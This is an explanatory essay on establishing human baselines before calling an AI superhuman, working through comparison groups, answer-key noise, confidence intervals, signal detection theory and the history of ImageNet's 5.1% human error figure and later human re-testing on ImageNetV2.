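# How to establish a credible human baseline before declaring an AI superhuman

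## What a human baseline is and what the word superhuman claims

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that an AI system also takes. Researchers collect baselines because a system's score is hard to interpret without one. A program that names the right bird in 84% of photographs may be remarkable or useless, depending on how well people do on the same photographs. When the program scores higher than the people tested, its developers or the press often call it superhuman.

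The word "superhuman" has no fixed meaning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what could follow human-level AI, ask "But on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?", and then leave the details aside. The conditions under which each side took the test also matter, as does how the examiners turned answers into a score. A claim that an AI is superhuman can therefore be checked only if it specifies four things: a comparison group (the people whose scores make up the baseline), a task, a set of conditions and a score.

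Authors most often leave out the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that take images as well as text, and found that 49 gave a human baseline. Only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested, and one other stated their screen resolution.

A human baseline also depends on the tools people have. Better technology lets people do more, so the bar rises over time. In the extreme case, as Genewein and colleagues observe, people could match any superintelligence by building one first. They therefore fix the technology at 2010 levels. A superintelligence in their sense must outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with that technology. In the same report, human-level AI has to match only the median person.

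Some published baselines are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares people and AI on a range of benchmarks and puts people at 100% on two of them, one of workplace tasks and one of household tasks for robots, because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. But people make mistakes on routine tasks, so an assumed 100% probably makes the AI look worse than a test of real people would.

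### One test, several verdicts

Suppose a test consists of 200 photographs, each showing one of two similar warbler species, and the observer has to identify the species. An AI system gets 84% right. All the numbers here are invented.

| Comparison group | Human score | Is the AI above it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty members of the public, average | 75% | Yes |
| Ten ornithologists, average | 88% | No |
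| The best of the ten ornithologists | 94% | No |
| Five members of the public, majority vote | about 90% | No |

The last row doesn't involve an expert. If each of five people is right on 75% of the photographs, and their mistakes are independent, then at least three of the five are right on about 90% of them. So the AI scores nine points higher than the average member of the public, but about six points lower than a majority vote of five such people. Real panels gain less because people tend to get the same hard photographs wrong, but they still gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that majority voting raised human accuracy on all but one of its datasets.

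A single leaderboard can mix the two kinds of baseline. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks with scores for both people and programs. For most of the tasks, the human score came from a majority vote. For one, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was the average of individual scores, 80%. The best programs in their comparison scored slightly lower, at 77.7%, and might have trailed a majority vote by more.

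The best person's score partly reflects luck, which makes it a less reliable baseline, even though beating the best means beating everybody. If fifty people all had a true accuracy of 75%, the top scorer on a 200-photograph test would still be expected to reach about 82%. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, note more generally that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They prefer to report the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms.

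*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, sets an even higher bar. At least two of its 24 experts attempted each task, with the same computing and time budgets as the AI. The baseline combines the best human attempt on each task, so its total may be higher than any single expert achieved.

Percentiles are also ambiguous unless the population is specified. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a Google DeepMind scheme that calls a system "expert" from the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "virtuoso" from the 99th, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms all humans. The scheme classes the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, both of which beat champions, as virtuosos and the later chess program Stockfish as superhuman. Burnell and colleagues would instead test a demographically representative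 sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the whole world population as the reference, and criticise the habit of testing whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. Because they cannot test everyone, they estimate how people would score by having a language model extrapolate from existing samples, including the PISA school tests.

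### Tests, answer keys and scores

Machine-learning researchers train a program on one part of their data, the training set, and score it on another part that they have held back, the test set. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes what may be the first case. Woody Bledsoe had letters and digits written by fifty people, from a collection that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky had made at Bell Labs. He used forty writers for training and the other ten for testing. If he had tested on the same forty, a program that had only memorised their handwriting would have appeared to read well.

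Even a clean division between training and test data fails if the two sets differ in kind. In a contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in the early 1990s, the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from high-school students. Such a difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift. Simard, Le Cun and Denker report in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* that their program did much worse on the students' digits than on held-out digits from the census workers.

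People and programs are both scored against an answer key, the list of labels that counts as correct. Other people usually made the key, so some of its labels are wrong or arbitrary, and these are called label noise. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (Chaaban and Scheessele, 2007) gives a small example of how label noise affects human scores. Four students read 2,007 handwritten digits from American mail, with an average error of 2.57%. Four of the labels were plainly mistaken, and removing those digits lowered the error to 2.37%. The students' counts of correct answers did not change, so all four students had been marked wrong on all four digits for reading them properly.

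Accuracy also depends on how many guesses count and which labels are accepted. For example, a photograph might show a desk with a laptop and a mug on it, while the answer key lists only "desk". An observer answers "laptop", then "mug", then "desk". Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the first guess matches the single listed label, so this answer is wrong. Top-5 accuracy allows any of five guesses to match, so the answer is right. It is also right under multi-label accuracy if reviewers have rechecked the image and accepted all three objects as correct.

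Any score on a finite test depends partly on chance, and a confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the observed score reasonably well. On BoolQ, the SuperGLUE task of answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% on only 100 questions, and the best program scored 92.4%. A standard 95% interval around the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, so the choice of questions alone could explain the program's lead. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that different crowd workers might have done better or worse.

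When people and a program answer the same items, a paired test makes better use of the data. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) provides data for such a test. It compares a pair of language models trained for the purpose with a majority vote of 48 experts on the same 89 research pitches in management. Both were right on 24 pitches and both were wrong on 20, so those 44 don't show which is better. Of the other 45, the AI alone was right on 32 and the experts alone on 13. McNemar's test uses only these 45. If neither side were better, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The AI outperformed this panel on these pitches, though the 89 exclude those on which the experts' vote was tied. Error consistency, a related quantity, measures how much two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone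 predict.

### Tools from the study of perception

Psychophysics is the experimental study of how measured changes in a stimulus change what people perceive. Long before anyone compared people with neural networks, psychophysicists had to work out how to measure a human observer's performance fairly.

In a forced-choice task, the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Cautious people can't skip the hard items, and guessing has a known success rate, such as 50% with two options or 6.25% with sixteen. Image classifiers likewise return an answer for every image. Chaaban and Scheessele, for example, told their students to respond even when a digit was ambiguous.

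Researchers also control how long an image stays on the screen. The visual system keeps processing an image after it disappears, so they immediately show a mask, a meaningless pattern that interrupts this processing. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, Mezrich flashed a word or a single letter, covered it with visual noise and then offered a choice of answers. Under the older procedure that served as his control, observers' accuracy was about six percentage points higher for words than for single letters. An effect of that size would be hard to find if people could look for as long as they liked.

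A different problem arises when the task is to detect whether something is present. Suppose two baggage screeners each look at 100 bags that contain a knife and 100 that do not. The first stops 80 of the bags with knives and 20 of those without, while the second stops 93 with knives and 42 without. The second screener is better by the number of knives found, but the first is better by accuracy over all 200 bags, at 80% against 75.5%.

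Signal detection theory resolves this by separating the ability to tell from the willingness to say yes. *Beyond detection rate*, a primer on the theory, sets out the model: the observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and says yes when it exceeds a personal criterion. Yes is a hit if the knife is there and a false alarm if it isn't; no is a miss or a correct rejection. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the usual formulas:

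- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Both screeners have d′ = 1.68, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds of case apart. Their criteria are 0 and −0.64, and the negative value means the second screener leans towards saying yes.

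The arithmetic works only if the examiner records the two kinds of error separately, a point that *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* makes about tasters who have to pick out slightly rancid food. Confidence ratings provide more information. *Not Just a Pot*, a study of picture memory in cannabis users, had people rate their certainty on six levels, which yields a hit rate and a false alarm rate for every level from the strictest to the most lenient. Plotting these pairs of rates and joining the points gives the ROC curve. The area under it is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect discrimination, and a general leaning towards yes or no does not affect it. Under the bell-curve model, both screeners would have an area of about 88%. A program that assigns every bag a number produces a whole curve, but a person who only says yes or no produces one point, so the program's area is not comparable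 with the person's hit rate.

### Contests, answer keys and unsolved problems

Board games provide the most direct evidence for a superhuman claim. When Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, the rules determined the winner, so grading errors could not affect the result. The contest still needs stated conditions, such as the time per move, but the comparison group is clear.

If an answer key made by people defines what is correct, no program can be more correct than the key, and a program that is right where the key is wrong loses a mark. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) distinguishes how often a program gives the true answer from how often it agrees with human annotators, two quantities that benchmarks tend to merge. The first cannot be observed, so the paper bounds it using the second, which can be counted.

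Agreement among annotators gives an upper bound on their accuracy. If two annotators are each right with probability p, and their successes are independent or positively correlated, then both are right, and therefore agree, at least p² of the time. So p is at most the square root of their agreement rate. If many annotators agree pairwise on 81% of items, the average annotator is right on at most about 90%. The program's agreement with the annotators' majority vote gives a lower bound on its accuracy, provided that when the majority is wrong, the program is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the majority's mistake. If the program agrees with the majority on 92% of items, its accuracy is then at least 92%, so we can conclude that it beats the average annotator without knowing any of the true answers.

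Xu and colleagues applied this to sentiment classification and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that several models were superhuman with high probability. However, the result depends heavily on the proviso. A model trained on human labels may well have learned the annotators' shared mistakes, which would make its agreement with them weaker evidence. The result also concerns the average annotator, so a panel of annotators that votes could still be better than the model.

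When an AI solves a problem that no person had solved, the comparison needs neither a human opponent nor an answer key. The baseline is the record of everyone in the field who tried, with whatever tools and time they had. Genewein and colleagues list one such result from 2026, a proof, constructed with AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down after a finite time (finite-time blowup). How much such a solution demonstrates depends on how many capable people had worked on the problem and for how long. It also doesn't give a success rate, because it doesn't show how many other problems the same system tried and failed to solve.

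### How human scores entered machine learning

Comparisons between experts and formulas are older than machine learning. Xu and colleagues trace them to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared experts' predictions with those of simple linear models, and to later work in which a model trained to imitate experts predicted better than the experts. In character recognition, researchers first used human scores to assess the quality of their data.

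In the 1960s John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a program to read Highleyman's letters and digits. The program misread 31.7% of them, while people misread 15.7% in informal trials, as Hardt and Recht recount. The team took the human error rate as a sign that the images, at 12 by 12 dots, were too coarse, and asked for at least 20 by 20.

The comparison that later authors cite dates from 1991, when Jane Bromley and Eduard Säckinger of AT&T put the human error on the 2,007 postal digits at 2.5%. Their report was proprietary, and when Chaaban and Scheessele wrote to both authors for a copy, neither could produce one. Simard and colleagues, also at AT&T, give the same figure. Two members of their group labelled the digits by hand, and the two sets of labels disagreed on 2.5% of them. Simard and colleagues' program erred on 2.6%, and on 2.4% after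 a refinement, which is below the human figure by about two digits in 2,007. They used the human score to indicate how hard the test was, and did not announce that a machine had overtaken people.

Two more groups of people read the same digits. In a 2002 study, four readers had an error rate of 1.51%. But they worked from printed sheets of about 120 digits each, so they could compare a doubtful digit with its neighbours, and somebody then had to read their handwritten answers. In 2007, Chaaban and Scheessele showed the digits one at a time on a screen, took the answers by mouse, and found an error rate of 2.37%. A program with an error rate of 2% would be superhuman by the 1991 and 2007 baselines but not by the 2002 baseline.

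NIST's staff met the same difficulty while preparing the students' digits for their contest. Single characters cut out of a form can be ambiguous, and Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1993), in *Machine-assisted human classification of segmented characters for OCR testing and training*, concluded that an accuracy rate is "meaningless without reference to human performance on the same set of characters". One system in the contest had an error rate of 1.6% on digits, while 21 others had between 3.2% and 5.1%, but nobody could yet say whether 1.6% was good. In 1997, *Comparison of Human and Machine Word Recognition* still used human readers to find out where a system for degraded print could improve.

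Later, the human score became a threshold for programs to beat. In image recognition the threshold was 5.1%, one person's error rate on the ImageNet photographs, and neural networks beat it in 2015. In language understanding, leaderboards ranked the human score alongside the programs' scores, and its rank fell as programs improved. By 2023 it was 8th on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension. Declerck and colleagues point out that Deep Blue had to face Kasparov, and that IBM's Watson had to face two *Jeopardy!* champions. By contrast, the people whom programs overtook on ReCoRD, a reading task in SuperGLUE, were crowd workers paid an average of $3.60 an hour.

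## ImageNet in 2015 and the 5.1% error of one person

The 5.1% human error rate that neural networks beat on ImageNet in 2015 came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford laboratory that organised the ImageNet contest. In the late summer of 2014, he labelled 1,500 photographs at about one a minute. A second person labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%, but only Karpathy's figure became known as human-level performance.

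### A thousand categories and five guesses

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. From 2010 its makers held a yearly contest on part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's history. From 2012 the contest used a fixed list of 1,000 categories, about 120 of which were breeds of dog. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs, with at least 732 for every category. They submitted five guesses for each of 100,000 test photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The official score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

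The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The 2014 winner was GoogLeNet, a neural network from Google. Karpathy wanted to know how good 6.7% was.

People score below 100% even though people made the answer key, because contestants have a harder task than the labellers did, as Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. To collect pictures of Border terriers, for example, the organisers searched the web for the name and then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture showed one. The workers considered one category at a time, while a contestant has to choose from the whole list, which includes all the other terriers.

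### The search for a willing annotator

Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph on one side and the 1,000 categories on the other. The page grouped similar categories, such as motor vehicles, and showed 13 example photographs from the training set beside each category's name. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it by text before clicking on five categories.

He had done something similar about four years earlier with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. He scored 94% when the best program scored 77%. ImageNet was much harder. Karpathy and his colleagues first considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers and then undergraduates. Even friends in the laboratory who had worked with the categories for some time found the task extremely difficult. Karpathy organised a labelling party for them, and later used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the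 list to about 100 categories per photograph. People still overlooked categories, and their error rates reached 13–15%.

In the end he did the work himself. He practised on 500 photographs from the validation set, a separate set whose labels were available, and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. Some photographs took seconds, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes. He said he enjoyed only about the first 200. One more colleague agreed to spend a few hours on the task, and practised on 100 photographs.

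The baseline came from a self-selected participant, the one person willing to work at the task for about 25 hours, after less committed people had produced scores he judged uncompetitive. This is a reasonable way to find out how well a person can do, but it does not estimate how well people usually do.

### Two annotators against one network

GoogLeNet classified the same photographs as both annotators. The counts below are from Russakovsky and colleagues.

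| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice photographs | 500 | 100 |
| Test photographs | 1,500 | 258 |
| Both person and GoogLeNet right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Karpathy's error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than GoogLeNet's. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that a lead that large would occur by chance 2.2% of the time if the two were equally good. Their test assumed that he and the network had seen separate sets of photographs, but both saw the same ones, so McNemar's test suits the data better. Karpathy alone was right on 72 photographs and GoogLeNet alone on 46, which gives a probability of about 1%, so the evidence for the human lead is somewhat stronger than the published figure suggests.

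The second annotator did worse than the same network. GoogLeNet correctly classified 24 photographs that the annotator got wrong, while the annotator correctly classified 8 that GoogLeNet got wrong. A split this uneven would also occur less than 1% of the time by chance. So in 2014 GoogLeNet was below human level compared with the first annotator and above it compared with the second. Both annotators used the same interface and scoring rule, but the first had practised five times as much.

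Karpathy and a second annotator both labelled 204 of the photographs. They were both right on 174, Karpathy alone was right on 19, the second annotator alone was right on 6, and neither was right on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues used these counts to estimate the error of an "optimistic" human, who gets a photograph right if either annotator did. That error is 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs.

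A pair of people couldn't count on reaching 2.4%, because the two annotators had up to ten guesses per photograph between them, and someone who had to cut these to five wouldn't know which to keep. There is only thin evidence for the suggestion by Russakovsky and colleagues that human errors are not strongly correlated, so that a larger group might do better still. If the two people's errors had been independent, they would have shared about one error in the 204 photographs, but they shared five. Two of those five photographs had wrong labels, which a group could have matched only by repeating the mistake.

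### What the person and the network got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through Karpathy's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by hand and estimated how many were due to each cause. The table lists the main causes.

| Cause of error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Closely similar categories, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
| Not aware that the category was on the list | 18 | none |
| Several listed objects in one photograph | 12 | 24 |
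| Wrong label in the answer key | about 5 | about 5 |
| Too few example photographs | 4 | none |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photograph altered with a colour or contrast filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow of the object | 0 | 6 |

The person and the network made different kinds of mistakes. A person who sees a few feathers near someone's hand can infer that the hand is holding a quill, but GoogLeNet often missed such objects even when nothing else was in the picture. GoogLeNet did have an advantage with dog breeds, because it had learned each one from hundreds of examples, while Karpathy had only 13. If all 13 Kelpies were black, an annotator might reasonably conclude that a brown dog wasn't a Kelpie.

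Some of these errors have little to do with vision. In 18 cases, Karpathy didn't consider the right category because he had forgotten, or never noticed, that it was available. About half of the second annotator's errors were of this kind. If we remove those 18 and the 4 caused by too few examples, Karpathy's error falls from 5.1% to 3.6%. If we also remove the 28 on closely similar categories, as if he could have consulted specialists in dogs, birds and snakes, it falls to 1.7%. From a rougher calculation based on his own error types, Karpathy thought that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, and that about 2% was an optimistic limit.

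Such errors should count if the score is meant to measure how well a person sorts photographs into these 1,000 categories, since forgetting a category can produce a wrong label just as misperceiving a photograph can. But anyone making a claim about human eyesight should exclude them, because more practice or a better menu would have prevented many of them.

Some photographs show several objects, and the answer key names only one. That label is correct but arbitrary, so these photographs are not among the five with wrong labels (0.3% of the sample). They account for 12 of the human errors and 24 of GoogLeNet's. Russakovsky and colleagues think people have a slight advantage here, since they can sometimes tell which object the photographer meant to show.

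### The claims of February 2015

Five months after Karpathy published his account, two teams reported lower error rates than his. At Microsoft, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.94% on the full test set, using a more adaptable version of the network's basic unit and a better way to set its starting weights. At Google, *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported 4.82%, achieved by rescaling the inputs to the network's layers during training. Its abstract describes this as "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", but there were only two raters and GoogLeNet had already beaten one of them the year before, so Karpathy was the only rater newly surpassed.

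Each result came from combining the predictions of six networks. On the validation set, Microsoft's best single network had an error of 5.71% and Google's had 5.82%, both higher than Karpathy's. So in each case, six networks together had scored better than one person working alone. Nobody had measured a panel of people. The closest figure was the 2.4% error for the two annotators combined, which neither group of networks matched.

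He and colleagues report that the 5.1% human error rate came from one well-trained annotator, who had 13 example images per category and labelled a random subset of 1,500 images. They write that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Their own system failed on 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

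Microsoft's publicity included the caveats, but after the headline claim. Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, opens by saying that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" on the contest's categories, and later refers to the algorithm "eclipsing human understanding". Further down, the researcher Jian Sun explains that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow, which computers sometimes get wrong, but that computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

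### How much a single annotator can prove

Karpathy's 76 errors on 1,500 photographs give an error rate p of 5.07%. The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of photographs. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% and Google's 4.82% are both well inside this interval.

At an error rate of 4.94%, Microsoft's system would get 74 of 1,500 photographs wrong, two fewer than Karpathy. Almost all the uncertainty is in the human score, because the networks were scored on 100,000 photographs and their error rates are accurate to about 0.13 points either way. Karpathy would have had to label about 115,000 photographs, more than the test set contains, to make his interval as narrow as the gap between the two error rates.

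A paired test would normally help, but He and colleagues couldn't run one because they had no access to the test labels. Even a paired test would not have supported the claim if the lead was only two photographs. A network would have needed an error rate below about 4.0% to fall outside the interval.

Like the interval for BoolQ, this one accounts only for chance in the choice of test items and not for differences between people, which were much larger here. One annotator gives no information about those differences, and two give very little. The two annotators' average error is 8.5%. If we treat them as a random sample of trained people, the standard 95% interval for the average of all such people extends 44 points either side of that figure, so it excludes hardly any plausible value.

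The 5.1% figure still has much in its favour. Karpathy was practised and patient, had an interface built for the purpose, and could take as long as he liked. Many baselines rest on people who had none of these advantages. A network that matched his error rate did far better than almost anyone would without training.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports how five people without special training did on the public version of Karpathy's interface. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample, and each of them stopped refining a guess when their patience ran out. Even so, their median error of 19% is almost four times Karpathy's 5.1%.

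When networks overtook people therefore depends on which people we compare them with. The table compares each human error rate with those of the contest winners up to 2014 and the two results of February 2015. The groups labelled different photographs, so small differences mean little.

| Comparison group | Top-5 error | When a network first scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Five untrained people, median | 19% | 2012 |
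| Karpathy's colleagues, with a shortened list | up to 13–15% | 2013 |
| Second annotator, after 100 practice photographs | 12.0% | 2013, by 0.3 points |
| Karpathy, after 500 practice photographs | 5.1% | 2015, within the margin of error |
| Either annotator right | 2.4% | Not by February 2015 |

The top of the human range is missing from this table because people don't classify ImageNet photographs for a living or for sport. AI Impacts points out that nobody knows how well a talented person would do after long training. The human baseline for ImageNet came from a researcher who had practised on 500 photographs, not from an expert comparable to Kasparov in chess.

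Karpathy objected to treating his score as the human level. On 14 February 2015, after the first reports that networks had beaten it, he added a note to his account: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People can lower their error rate with more effort and expertise, and his 5.1% and his colleagues' 15% were two points on that curve.

The February results support the claim that six combined networks matched one diligent annotator, whom few people would equal at this task. That claim is narrower than the one in Microsoft's subtitle. Testing whether the networks had surpassed trained people in general required more annotators. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five and found that only the latest models of 2020 were on a par with the best of them.

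## Five trained people tested on old and new ImageNet photographs

Shankar and colleagues tested their five people on photographs drawn half from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later imitation of it. Every model lost accuracy on the newer photographs, while none of the five people lost more than one percentage point. The best model of early 2020 roughly matched the five people's average accuracy on the original photographs but scored below all five on the newer ones.

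### A second ImageNet from the same recipe

By 2019, researchers had been scoring their models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years. They mostly used the validation set, and often chose between versions of a model by their scores on it. A model chosen this way may do worse on other photographs, a problem known as overfitting to the test set. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set by following the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

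The researchers collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and limited them to ones uploaded in a similar period. They then paid Mechanical Turk workers to look at grids of 48 photographs, one category at a time, and select every photograph that showed that category. At least ten workers judged each photograph. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, a rough measure of how easily people can see that the label fits.

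Each grid also included some photographs from the original validation set, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequencies for the old photographs in the same way. For each of the 1,000 categories, they drew ten new photographs with a distribution of selection frequencies similar to that of the old ones, and removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the old.

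Models' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, though it would have been about the same if the imitation had been perfect. The best model in the comparison fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

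### Why the models did worse

The drop is too large to be due to chance, because with 10,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error for a model's accuracy is at most one percentage point either way.

Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because they came out of the longest series of adjustments to the old photographs. But the newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the scores well:

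new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point of accuracy gained on the old photographs brought 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that years of reusing the test set had done little harm, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. They also tested other explanations, for example by retuning models and training them on part of the new data, but none accounted for the size of the drop.

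The remaining possible explanation was the photographs themselves. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs, changing only the selection rule.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
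| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs. "ImageNetV2" usually means the matched set.

The matched set was harder even though its selection frequencies were supposed to be the same as the originals'. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a likely reason and illustrates it with coins. Suppose some trick coins always land heads, and someone flips them and a pile of ordinary coins ten times each. The person keeps the ordinary coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but they will average only five heads over the next ten flips.

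Judgements from ten workers per photograph are similarly noisy. Most Flickr candidates were poorer than ImageNet photographs, so some of those that scored well did so by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. They estimated that if the two sets had truly matched, the average accuracy drop would have been 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, instead of 11.7. They also rebuilt the new set using only five workers' judgements per photograph, and the accuracy drop grew from about 12 points to 14.

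So ImageNetV2 is harder than its makers intended, at least in the sense that fewer crowd workers confirm its labels. People who have to name the objects may not find it harder, and a small experiment by Recht and colleagues gave a hint that they don't. The team had remade CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, in the same way. They tested people on the old and new images that models found hardest, and average accuracy was about the same on both. They called for a proper test of people on ImageNet.

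### An answer key that accepts more than one label

Before testing anyone, Shankar and colleagues had to decide what would count as a correct answer. Top-1 scoring is too strict when a photograph shows objects from several ImageNet categories, and top-5 scoring can be too lenient. For example, ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so an observer who can't tell them apart can name all five and be marked correct.

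They therefore used multi-label accuracy, which requires somebody to decide which labels are correct for each photograph. From November 2018, three of the five people, known as A, B and C, reviewed the predictions of 72 published models for 40,683 photographs, 20,000 from the original validation set and the rest from the three sets that Recht and colleagues had built. The reviewers spent three months marking each of the 182,597 different predictions correct or incorrect, and consulted a judge with 20 years' experience of dog competitions about the hardest dog photographs.

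They found that 18.2% of the original photographs had more than one correct label, and that these had 2.3 on average. Usually the photograph showed several objects. Sometimes the categories overlapped, as with "African elephant" and "tusker", which covers any animal with visible tusks. In other cases nobody could tell whether, for instance, a stretch of water was a lake or the sea.

The typical model's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. The models' ranking changed little, so the choice of score matters less for comparing models with each other than for judging how close any of them is to a person.

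### Two months of practice and 36 hours of testing

All five people began training on 14 October 2019, using 3,000 validation photographs that would not appear in the test. Much of the training dealt with the problems that had led to Karpathy's mistakes in 2014. The group set up drills on sets of similar categories, such as terriers, monkeys, insects, or marmots and beavers, using software that showed immediately whether each answer was right. They also reviewed one another's answers together. They compiled what they learned into a 400-page labelling guide, with detailed entries describing the features that distinguish each of 431 categories from similar ones.

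For the test, Shankar and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, balanced across the categories, and shuffled them together. None of the five people had practised on ImageNetV2. They had 28 days to finish and could consult the guide and 100 example photographs per category, compared with the 13 per category that Karpathy had. They could also search for a category by name or browse a map of all 1,000 categories.

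The median time per photograph was 26 seconds, but some took up to 40 minutes. The whole task took a median of 36 hours, or an average of 65 seconds per photograph, so the slower half of the photographs must have taken roughly four-fifths of the time.

The answer key contained only labels that some model had guessed, so a person who correctly named an object that every model had missed would have lost the point. After the test, all five people reviewed the 2,000 photographs again. They could not look up their own answers, and every photograph came with both model and human guesses so that reviewers couldn't assume a label was human. They left the labels of 1,320 photographs unchanged, added labels to 531 and modified those of 239. Even this key was not final, and other researchers rescored the best annotator in 2022.

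### Who scored higher on which photographs

The table shows multi-label accuracy for the five people and three of the models. ResNet-50 is a widely used older network. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best available in early 2020, and FixRes was first trained on a billion photographs from Instagram.

| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
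| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |

On the original photographs, FixRes scored higher than A and B and lower than C, D and E. The five people averaged 95.2%, just below FixRes. On ImageNetV2 they averaged 94.6%, five points above FixRes, and all five scored higher than it did. In 2020, someone could have cited the human average on the original photographs to call FixRes superhuman, but not the average on ImageNetV2.

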